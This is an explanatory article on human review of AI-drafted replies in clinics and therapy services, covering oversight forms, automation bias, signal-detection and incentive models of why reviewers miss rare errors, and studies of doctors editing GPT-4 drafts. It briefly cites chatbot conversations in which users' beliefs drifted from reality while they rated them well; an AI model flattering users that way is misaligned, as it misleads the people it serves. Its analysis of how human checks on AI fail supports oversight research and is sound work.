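# Human oversight of AI-assisted conversations and how well it prevents harm

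## Forms of human oversight in an AI-assisted conversation

In human oversight of an AI-assisted conversation, an organisation assigns a person, the reviewer, to check what an AI system writes to somebody else. Clinics use this oversight when answering patients' messages, and tutoring and mental health services use it with students and clients. The AI is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Arrangements differ in when the reviewer reads the AI's messages and what the reviewer can then do about them. Both affect how often a harmful message does damage. A harmful message is one that could injure the recipient through a false statement, an omission, a missed emergency or damaging encouragement.

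An invented example shows how the forms of oversight differ. One evening a man writes to his clinic through its website. His chest has felt tight since the afternoon, the feeling is spreading into his left arm, and he wonders whether his new blood pressure tablets are the cause. The AI drafts a polite reply that lists the tablets' common side effects, asks him not to change the dose on his own, and offers an appointment on Thursday. Each sentence is correct, but the reply doesn't tell him to call an ambulance.

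### From approval to full automation

Under approval before sending, a person must approve, edit or replace each AI message before it reaches the other party. For example, a nurse opens a drafted reply in her queue before the patient sees it. If she notices something missing, she adds it and the reply does no harm. Hospitals have tried this arrangement in daily work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes pilots in which clinicians nearly always had to edit the AI's drafts before sending them. This review delays replies, so a patient who may be having a heart attack gets no answer until the nurse reaches his message.

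A relay is a person who passes on the AI's words as their own, with little or no change. Suppose the nurse has forty messages left and sends the draft under her name after a glance. She saw the reply before the patient did, so the clinic formally has approval before sending. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls this rubber-stamping and argues that a person who must click "approve" every time, but exercises no judgment, does not oversee anything. The patient may be worse off than with an openly labelled chatbot, because he believes a nurse has considered his symptoms.

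Under live supervision, the AI sends its messages itself while a person watches and can interrupt. The supervisor sees each reply at about the same time as the patient, so she cannot stop him from reading it, but she can step in before he closes the page. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinic trial in which physicians supervised patients' chats with the diagnostic system AMIE in this way.

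In review after sending, the person steps in even later. She reads messages minutes or days after the AI sent them, and corrects them or follows up. By then the man has read the reply and perhaps gone to bed. Whether a call the next morning protects him depends on how fast the danger develops. The call may be soon enough to correct poor diet advice, but a blocked artery needs treatment sooner. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing periodic review, predicts that this form will spread because it scales better as AI systems do more on their own.

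In full automation, no person is assigned to check the AI's conversation, though the service may run software filters. Only the patient reads the reply, and the clinic may learn of the omission from a complaint or an ambulance record, if at all. Filters can be erratic. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service with messages from an invented patient who described suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the same message also included normal laboratory results.

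### What "human in the loop" covers

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely for several of these forms. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists apply it both to a person who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the phrase combines ideas from three separate traditions. Aviation contributed the operator who prevents accidents, the debate about autonomous weapons contributed the person who must authorise an action, and machine learning contributed the person whose feedback trains the model. Nicholas Jacobson also uses the phrase loosely in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, where he says that a human should stay in the loop for now and that the nature of the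 loop can vary. He mentions that people monitored the conversations in his own trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot.

Baum and Laux propose stricter definitions based on cause and effect. A human in the loop is a gate, meaning that the process produces no output without that person's contribution, as with approval before sending. A human on the loop is a switch, meaning that the process produces output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it, as with live supervision. A practical test is what happens when the reviewer leaves her desk. The chest-pain reply stays in the queue and the man waits if she is a gate, but he receives the reply with its omission if she is a switch.

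The test also distinguishes cases that look alike on a screen. Software might show a nurse each draft and send it to the patient after sixty seconds unless she objects. She sees the same text as in an approval queue, and sees it before the patient does, but Baum and Laux class this kind of veto window as a switch because the message is sent if she does nothing.

### What the reviewer can do, and when

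Oversight varies in what the reviewer can do as well as in when she reviews the conversation. She may have the power to edit or block a message, interrupt the AI mid-conversation, take over and write to the patient herself, or follow up later with a correction. The timing of her review limits which of these can still help.

| Form | Has the patient read the reply when a person first sees it? | Powers that can still help |
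|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | No | Edit, block, take over |
| Relay | No | The same, but the person barely uses them |
| Live supervision | Yes, or he is reading it now | Interrupt, take over, follow up |
| Review after sending | Yes, minutes or days ago | Follow up |
| Full automation | Yes, and perhaps nobody else ever sees it | None, since there is no reviewer |

Watching a conversation live does not give a person the power to intervene. For example, a supervisor who watches every chat live can do little if they have to ask a technician to stop one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitoring from intervening. Monitoring requires that the relevant signs are available and that the person notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible at that moment. They warn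 that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Follow-up can do more to prevent harm in a conversation than general accounts of oversight suggest. Baum and Laux treat periodic review as a way of improving the system's future output, because the decision under review has already taken effect. But a patient first reads a message and then acts on it or fails to act, so a reviewer who opens the log ten minutes after the reply was sent can still phone him with a correction.

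### When the person writes and the AI comments

The roles can also be reversed, with the nurse writing the reply and the AI suggesting changes before she sends it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the person remains the main decision-maker and the AI advises, and adds that many systems sold as human-in-the-loop are really of this type. In the American Academy's collection, Robert Levenson imagines a version for psychotherapy in which software reviews session recordings for signs of suicide risk. He observes that therapists rarely have anyone double-check their work after their training ends.

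If the nurse herself forgets to give the emergency advice, an AI that comments could catch the omission. The remaining danger is that the AI makes no comment and she takes that as approval.

### Kinds of harm

The easiest error to picture is a false statement. For example, the reply might assure the man that pain spreading into the arm is a usual side effect of his tablets. Because the claim appears in the text, a reviewer who knows it is false, or looks it up, can delete it.

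A reviewer can't strike out what an answer omits, and omissions appear to be the more common fault in medical answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that physicians had sent to specialists, and had specialists rate which recommendations each answer should contain. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried a potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. That share may be inflated, because an action that an answer implied but did not state often counted as missing. *IatroBench* (2026), which scored omissions separately from harmful content and used an AI model as the judge, found a similar pattern. Its six models all averaged 0.79 or higher for omissions and 0.61 or lower for harmful content. A reviewer who trusts the source may miss omissions because,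 as Wu and colleagues explain, an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one to such a reader.

A missed emergency is a failure to recognise that the recipient needs help at once. It can result from false reassurance or, as in the chest-pain reply, from an omission. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on emergency cases, 33 of 64 responses advised care within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department. Of these 33 misses, 28 concerned a worsening asthma attack. The service missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke.

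The measured failure rate depends a good deal on how failures are counted. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same four emergency cases through six other models. Under the original exam-style instructions, 17% of answers fell short of emergency care, compared with 50% when the models answered ordinary patient messages in free text. All the free-text answers that fell short had recommended same-day care, which was scored as one level too low. Whether "see a doctor today" is a miss depends on the case, and for a man with chest pain at nine in the evening it would be. Newer models still sometimes give advice that is not urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested respiratory questions and found this in 8% of high-risk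 cases for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1, with 50 responses from each.

Some harm builds over many turns and isn't visible in any single message. Suppose the man writes about his doctor every night for three weeks, the AI sympathises each time, and he eventually stops his treatment. A reviewer could reasonably approve every one of those replies. Satisfaction scores will not reliably expose this harm either. Mitchell and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations with the chatbot Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. Someone who reads the whole transcript afterwards has a better chance of seeing the drift than someone who approves messages one at a time, but sees it late. The reviewer who approves each message has the advantage with the chest-pain reply.

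### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to discount or fail to seek evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who explain that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for further information or think hard about the information they already have.

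An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, indicates how large automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The suggestions were staged and the task was to read images, so the percentages do not apply to a nurse reading text. The review considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose strengthens the bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

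Two related effects make this problem worse for people who review drafts. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's judgment if they see it before forming their own, and approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests in a row stop paying attention to them. The chest-pain draft is an anchor because it treats the message as a question about tablets, and a nurse who reads the draft first may go on to check whether the advice about tablets is right.

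### Two comparisons

A claim that human review protects people needs a comparison with the AI alone and another with the person alone, on similar messages. Suppose a clinic reports that, when nurses approve every AI draft, two replies in a thousand leave out emergency advice that the patient needed. If the AI alone would have left the advice out of twenty replies in a thousand, the nurses' review prevented nine in ten omissions. If the AI alone would have left it out of only two, review did not reduce the omission rate. And if the same nurses, writing without drafts, would have left it out of only one reply in a thousand, patients were safer before the clinic introduced the AI, however many bad drafts the nurses caught.

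Contributors to the American Academy's collection ask for much the same. Levenson wants studies of human practitioners and AI systems each working alone. He also wants to know how often terrible outcomes occur with human therapists before anyone judges AI systems by their terrible outcomes. Hank Greely would put the burden of proof on the AI's promoters, but allows that in some circumstances it might work better without "potentially interfering humans".

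How well AI-assisted physicians performed in the randomised part of the study by Wu and colleagues depends on the comparison. The study had 101 physicians write management plans for the specialist cases, some with an AI assistant and some with conventional resources only. The plans written with the AI were better than those written without it, but they scored below those of many AI systems working alone, partly because physicians left out sound recommendations from the assistant. The physicians used the AI as an adviser and did not review its drafts, so the result does not measure how many bad drafts a reviewer would stop.

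Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and rank it as the most demanding standard of effective oversight. A clinic may need only to compare the pair with the AI alone if it is deciding whether to keep a human reviewer, or with the person alone if it is deciding whether to use the AI. If nobody would otherwise have answered the patient, the relevant comparison is with doing nothing, which Wu and colleagues found had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested.

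## What theory predicts about a human check

How much a reviewer reduces harm depends first on two numbers. The base rate, p, is the share of all AI messages that are harmful before any check. The hit rate, h, is the share of those harmful messages that the reviewer stops or corrects. The share of all messages that are harmful and still get through is therefore

p(1 − h)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) starts from the same expression for any task in which a person checks an AI's output. The result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the person misses it.

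Suppose 1% of a clinic's AI drafts are harmful and the nurse catches 60% of those. Then 0.4% of all messages are harmful and reach a patient. Over a conversation of n messages, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p(1 − h))^n

if the messages are independent, meaning that a harmful or missed message makes the next one neither more nor less likely to be harmful or missed. For 20 messages the chance is about 7.7%, or one conversation in thirteen. Without the nurse it would be about 18.2%.

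The number of messages matters as much as the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an article on controlling AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives the example of a review agency. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. A clinic that uses AI to answer many more messages could likewise make each reply safer and still harm more patients.

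### When errors come in clusters

Messages within one conversation are rarely independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that work through many steps, describes how a system can keep and reuse an early mistake, and how one error can influence several later events. If the AI mistakes the man's chest tightness for a side effect in its first reply, it will probably base its next five replies on the same assumption. The nurse can also miss several errors in the same conversation, because once she has accepted the first reply, she may assume it is right when she reads the others.

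Suppose, as an extreme case of clustering, that all the harmful drafts fall in one conversation in a hundred, that every draft in those conversations is harmful, and that the nurse catches either all of them or none. The share of harmful messages that get through is still 0.4%, but they reach only 0.4% of patients instead of 7.7%, and each of those patients receives twenty harmful messages. So if errors cluster, the independence formula overstates how many people receive harmful messages and understates how many each of them receives.

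Systems with similar average error rates can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

### Signal detection theory

A high hit rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is good at spotting harm, since a nurse who stopped every draft would have a hit rate of 100%. Judging her skill also requires the false alarm rate, f, the share of acceptable drafts that she stops or changes as if they were harmful. Signal detection theory uses both rates to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm.

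The theory assumes that each draft leaves the nurse with some degree of suspicion. Harmful drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because a correct reply can look odd and the chest-pain reply looks fine. She stops a draft when her suspicion passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

d' = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between harmful and acceptable drafts as she perceives them. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold. When c is zero, the threshold is midway between the two groups, and a positive value means she must be more suspicious before she acts.

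A nurse with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d' of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7. Out of 10,000 drafts, 100 are harmful. She stops 60 of those and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 acceptable drafts. Only about one in nine of her stops is justified, although a false alarm rate of 5% sounds low.

The nurse may come to feel that her worries are nearly always groundless and become more reluctant to act. If her false alarm rate falls to 1% while her d' stays the same, her hit rate falls to about 33%. The table compares three nurses who are equally good at telling harmful drafts from acceptable ones and differ only in their thresholds.

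| Threshold | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Harmful drafts that get through, of 100 | Acceptable drafts stopped, of 9,900 | Justified stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.1 | 85% | 20% | 15 | 1,980 | 1 in 24 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 60% | 5% | 40 | 495 | 1 in 9 |
| High | 1.4 | 33% | 1% | 67 | 99 | 1 in 4 |

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much worse a miss is than a needless stop. For these nurses, the middle threshold is best in theory if a miss is about 26 times as bad as a needless stop, and the high threshold is best if it is only about 7 times as bad. Both ratios are far too low when the miss is a heart attack and the needless stop takes two minutes of editing, so the nurse should stop many more drafts than will feel reasonable to her.

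The other way to improve the check is to raise sensitivity. A nurse with a false alarm rate of 1% could still catch 60% of harmful drafts if her d' were about 2.6. Having the patient's record beside the draft might help, as might more time or better training.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and the readiness to report an error. Gaube and colleagues name some likely obstacles to detection, including poor interfaces, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training.

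Langer and colleagues also extend the theory to unfair outputs, and note that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Judging whether a message is harmful requires a standard too. For example, a nurse who approves a message saying "see a doctor today" has made an error only if the clinic counts that advice as harmful.

An experiment on AI reviewers shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge another AI's restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Each recommendation came with either no account of how the other AI had checked it or an account of varying detail. The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whether the account was absent or detailed. But the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the correct ones with no account and 96% with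 the most detailed account. The models could always see the evidence against each faulty recommendation, so we shouldn't expect a nurse looking for an omission to catch errors at a similar rate.

### Why people miss rare errors

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer's performance but doesn't explain why it gets worse. Much of the explanation comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants, and to some extent aircraft, where operators had gone from running a process to watching a computer run it. Designers considered people unreliable, so they automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, whose remaining job was to notice rare faults and take over.

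Bainbridge doubted that people can do this job. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, she concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore watch for unlikely faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem because, she wrote, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, if a clinic requires staff to click "approve" on each draft, they might click without noticing what the draft says.

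This decline in vigilance could reflect lower sensitivity, a higher threshold for acting, or both, and the remedy depends on the cause. A nurse who is too tired to take in what she reads needs a break, while one who still notices odd phrases but has stopped acting on them needs a reason to act.

Complacency is a related problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. This finding fits a nurse with an approval queue better than the vigilance studies do, because she has to make a decision about every draft while she also has phone calls to make and patients in the waiting room. A live supervisor who watches one quiet chat after another is more like Mackworth's observers.

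Bainbridge also predicted that people would lose the skills they need to take over. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the results. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running the process manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. For this reason, the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training. A nurse who has only ever approved drafts may miss omissions that one who has written thousands of replies might notice. Some medical evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison,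 so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

### How a better AI can weaken the check

A reviewer might also check less because checking has become a poor use of time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. The longer a person looks for a fault, the likelier they are to find it, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. Let t be the average time it takes to find a fault that is there, r the time to repair it, and L the loss from missing it, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only while the base rate is above

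p₀ = t / (L − r)

Above that level, the best checking time is t × ln(p / p₀), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a nurse needs one minute on average to find a fault and two minutes to repair it, and missing a fault is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of her time. Then p₀ is about 0.1%. If 1% of drafts are harmful, she should spend about 2.3 minutes on each draft, and she will catch 90% of the harmful ones. If the clinic buys a better AI and only 0.2% are harmful, she should spend about 0.7 minutes on each, and she will catch only 50%. In both cases 0.1% of all messages are harmful and get through, so the better AI saves the nurse time but doesn't make patients safer.

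The model predicts worse results if the reviewer trusts the AI too much. Suppose 1% of drafts are harmful but she believes only 0.1% are. She then sees no reason to check, and all the harmful drafts get through. Lijo shows that the share getting through stays exactly constant only under particular assumptions about how people find faults. Those assumptions aren't needed for the prediction that excess trust never improves the check and usually makes it faster and worse. Lijo's only experiment used an AI reviewer of financial briefs. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

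Lijo models a reviewer who cares about the whole loss. In practice, the nurse spends her own time checking, while the patient suffers most of the loss from a miss. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by the economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organisations must pay more to keep people vigilant as AI errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues prove more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. If the pay is a set amount per correct answer, the minimum amount in their proof rises tenfold when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

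Clinics rarely pay nurses per correct message, and nurses have professional duties and reputations to protect. The proof therefore shows that reviewers face a pressure, but not how much any of them will give in to it.

Yin and colleagues propose planting deliberate errors among the AI's outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The bonus makes careful review worthwhile however rare the natural errors are. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Some distrust may be welcome in an approval queue, where a needless stop causes a delay of a few minutes. The method would be unacceptable under live supervision, because the planted errors would reach patients.

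### Live supervision and the first harmful message

The formula p(1 − h) assumes that a reviewer who notices a harmful message can stop it. Under live supervision without a delay, the patient can read each message as soon as the supervisor can. Even if the supervisor notices every fault instantly, the chance that at least one harmful message reaches the patient in a conversation of n messages is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 20 messages and a base rate of 1%, that is 18.2%, the same as under full automation, because the conversation proceeds the same way until the supervisor first interrupts.

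*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats from earlier work four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (being able to know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The live supervisor may have the last three, but she has no causal power over the first harmful message.

She can, however, limit its effects. Let r now be the chance that her correction reaches the patient before he acts on the message and that he follows the correction. The share of messages that are harmful and not effectively corrected is p(1 − hr). If she notices 60% of harmful messages and half of her corrections work, this share is 0.7%, compared with 0.4% for a nurse with the same hit rate who approves messages before they go out.

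As with review after sending, the value of r depends on how quickly the danger develops. Bainbridge similarly says that an operator can shut down an industrial process by hand if it can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and she says engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In conversation, a message that encourages a person in crisis to act at once may leave no time for a correction.

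A delay lets the supervisor stop the first message, provided it is long enough. At about 240 words a minute, she needs nearly 40 seconds to read a 150-word reply. A sixty-second veto window would leave her about 20 seconds to think about it and check the patient's record. She also needs to know what came earlier in the chat. Bainbridge notes that plant operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who switches between chats has less chance to do this, however many chats one person can handle.

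Live supervision is more promising where harm builds up over many messages, as with the man who complains about his doctor every night. A supervisor who notices the pattern on the fourth night can still step in before the man stops his treatment.

### Shared blind spots

The hit rate measures how well a reviewer does on the messages the AI got wrong, which can be quite different from how well she does in general. Suppose the AI overlooks an emergency in 1% of messages, and a nurse working alone would overlook one in 2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would overlook the same emergency in only 0.02% of messages. But if the AI tends to fail on cases that are also hard for her, she might miss half of the emergencies it misses. Both would then overlook the same emergency in 0.5% of messages, 25 times as many.

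A less accurate reviewer could catch more of the AI's mistakes than a more accurate one who tends to miss the same emergencies as the AI. If the AI misses 1% of emergencies, and a reviewer misses 10% but is no more likely to miss the ones the AI missed, only 0.1% get past both. A clinic that chooses reviewers by overall accuracy could therefore choose someone who catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

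The nurse and the AI may share blind spots because they learned from the same incomplete guidelines, or because both see only what the patient wrote and neither knows about an illness he forgot to mention. The AI's draft can also anchor the nurse's judgment and lead her to overlook the same problems.

Bainbridge described a more basic difficulty that arises when an organisation uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the task. The human monitor then has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) repeats the point for AI and mentions medical diagnosis, where the people overseeing the system are the ones whose imperfections it is meant to overcome.

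This argument is weaker for conversation than for fast industrial control. Bainbridge was thinking partly of computers that weigh more factors than an operator can follow in real time, whereas a nurse can read every word of a draft reply and look up a doubtful claim. Omissions are still hard to catch, because she has to work out what the reply should contain.

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests, as a framework rather than an established finding, that clinicians and AI systems fail in different ways, which would make a human check more valuable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models reviewing AI-written clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions. It contrasts this with an experiment in which physicians reviewing drafted messages caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, only a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is rough because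 the tasks differed. Still, it gives the framework some indirect support, since it suggests that a second AI could share a blind spot that a person doesn't have.

### Predictions that need testing in conversation

The formulas for what gets through hold in any field where someone has measured the base rate and the hit rate and checked how errors cluster. The predictions about people are less secure. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching displays, and the prediction about lost skills comes from process control and aviation. The link between complacency and competing tasks comes from research on automated and decision support systems in general. Even within medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that relying on AI harms clinicians' performance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

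A nurse reading drafts may have two advantages over a plant operator. She reads each message at her own pace, and having something to do every minute or so may keep her alert. But she seldom learns what happened to a patient after a reply, whereas a plant operator often finds out when something has gone wrong. Without that feedback, she can't tell whether her threshold is too high or whether she trusts the AI too much.

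A clinic can't answer these questions from its ordinary records either. The records show which drafts the nurse stopped, but a harmful draft she approved looks the same as a good one. To find the misses, somebody has to plant known errors or have experts reread a sample of approved messages. Rereading takes a lot of work when errors are rare. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 drafts and find none harmful to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one draft in a thousand is harmful.

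Planting errors in an experiment reduces the number of drafts needed, but it can also make errors more common than they are in practice, and according to theory their rarity matters. If a quarter of the drafts contain an error, reviewers soon learn to expect one, and they may catch a larger share of errors than a nurse who sees one harmful draft in a hundred.

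## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers catch bad drafts

An experiment can measure how often reviewers miss a harmful draft only if someone other than the reviewer knows which drafts are harmful. The experiments on replies to patients only partly meet this condition, so the clearest measurements of how often people catch a wrong suggestion come from tasks less like a conversation.

### Oncologists editing replies to cancer patients

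In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios, each with a medical history and a patient's question, and an oncologist corrected them to make them realistic. Each of the six doctors first answered 26 messages without help, then edited GPT-4's draft replies to 26 different messages until they were fit to send. The doctors didn't know where the drafts came from, and 31% of the time they thought a person had written them.

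After each edit, the doctor rated the original draft. Two doctors each handled 56 of the messages and one handled each of the other 44, which made 156 ratings. In 91 of them (58%), the doctor found the draft acceptable without changes. In 11 (7.1%), the doctor thought it could cause severe harm, and in one (0.6%), that it could cause death.

Some summaries instead give a figure of 7.7%, which combines the ratings for severe harm and death (12 out of 156). For example, *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, from Harvard Medical School's AIM Program, describes 7.7% of the drafts as posing safety risks. The press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, gives separate figures for severe harm and death. The confusion may have begun with the preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues,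 2023). Its abstract gives "11/156 (7.7%)", which pairs the count for severe harm alone with the percentage for severe harm and death together.

Even the correct figure doesn't measure how often messages are harmful. The doctors rated how serious any harm from the unedited draft would be, and separately how likely harm was. They considered the likelihood low in 128 ratings (82%). The 12 most serious ratings could also refer to as few as six drafts, since more than half of the drafts were each rated by two doctors. In most of the harmful drafts, GPT-4 misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the patient's situation was, as in the chest-pain reply.

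The doctors made larger changes to the drafts they rated as more harmful, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors recognised the bad ones. We can't tell from this what share of the harmful drafts they caught, because the same doctor edited and rated each draft. A doctor who overlooked an emergency would have left the draft alone and then rated it as safe. Nobody rated the edited replies for harm, so we don't know whether the changes were enough.

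The edited replies stayed close to the drafts. Replies averaged 34 words when doctors wrote alone, 169 when GPT-4 drafted them, and 160 after doctors edited the drafts. A physician from outside the group of six sorted the content of every reply into ten categories, such as self-care advice or an instruction to come in urgently, and a second physician checked a sample. The content of the edited replies differed clearly from what doctors wrote alone, but not detectably from the drafts. Doctors writing alone more often told the patient to come in, or described what they would do next, such as ordering a test. The drafts more often gave long explanations and self-care advice, and the doctors tended to leave these in.

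In Chen and colleagues' preprint, the edited replies recommended urgent evaluation less often than the doctors' own replies did. This difference matters most for safety, but the evidence for it is weaker. Fifty-six messages had two replies each, and the difference was statistically significant with only one of the two sets. The drafts do not seem to have made the doctors think patients were less ill, since they thought the patient was having a severe medical event in 34% of ratings when they had a draft and 22% when they wrote alone. Some doctors may have recognised the danger and still sent a reply that understated it, although "to come in" was among the phrases they most often added.

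The doctors' own replies are also an uncertain standard. When two doctors answered the same message unaided, their agreement on clinical content was only 0.10, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With drafts, it rose to 0.52. Drafts may have made the doctors' advice more consistent, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting GPT-4's assessment of the patient rather than using the draft only to phrase their own.

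The test conditions differed from those of a live conversation. The doctors handled single messages from invented patients who never wrote back, and worked outside their usual record system. Such conditions are common in this research. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages.

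Drafts have improved since GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 selected messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, averaged 2.95 on a five-point quality scale. Drafts from the institution's own systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the clinicians thought these would need less editing. Cao and colleagues did not establish that the drafts were safe. If the newer drafts contain fewer harmful errors, theory predicts that doctors will check them less closely than the six oncologists checked GPT-4's.

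### Ophthalmologists with and without a draft

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another directly edited a draft by the model GPT-4o, and a third told the AI what to change in the draft. Two doctors from another group then rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

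Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for answers written from scratch, 7 for directly edited answers and 5 for answers edited by instruction. Each group had 144 answers. The answers that began as drafts also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. Doctors with drafts therefore did better than doctors alone, but we can't tell whether they did better than the AI alone, because nobody rated the unedited drafts. The oncology study has ratings of the drafts but not of the finished replies, so neither study shows what share of bad drafts reviewers caught.

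The answers doctors wrote from scratch were also a weak baseline. They averaged about 90 characters, or roughly 15 words, compared with 335 characters for the directly edited ones. Some of the harm in the shorter answers may have come from what they left out.

Doctors who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (24%). They spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, based on the average times Sharma and colleagues report. Reading 60 words takes about 15 seconds, which leaves six seconds to decide whether the advice is right, though that may be enough for a surgeon who answers the same questions every week.

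The doctors did catch some plain errors. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and both doctors who worked from it corrected this. Another doctor objected to a draft that told patients to fast for six hours. That suits a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic, for which two hours is enough.

Doctors also left in some advice they disagreed with. One surgeon tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their head, but he kept a draft's recommendation to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". He said he had edited only where he strongly disagreed, so in terms of signal detection theory, his threshold for editing was high. Better training in spotting errors would not have changed the outcome, because he had noticed the difference and chosen not to act on it.

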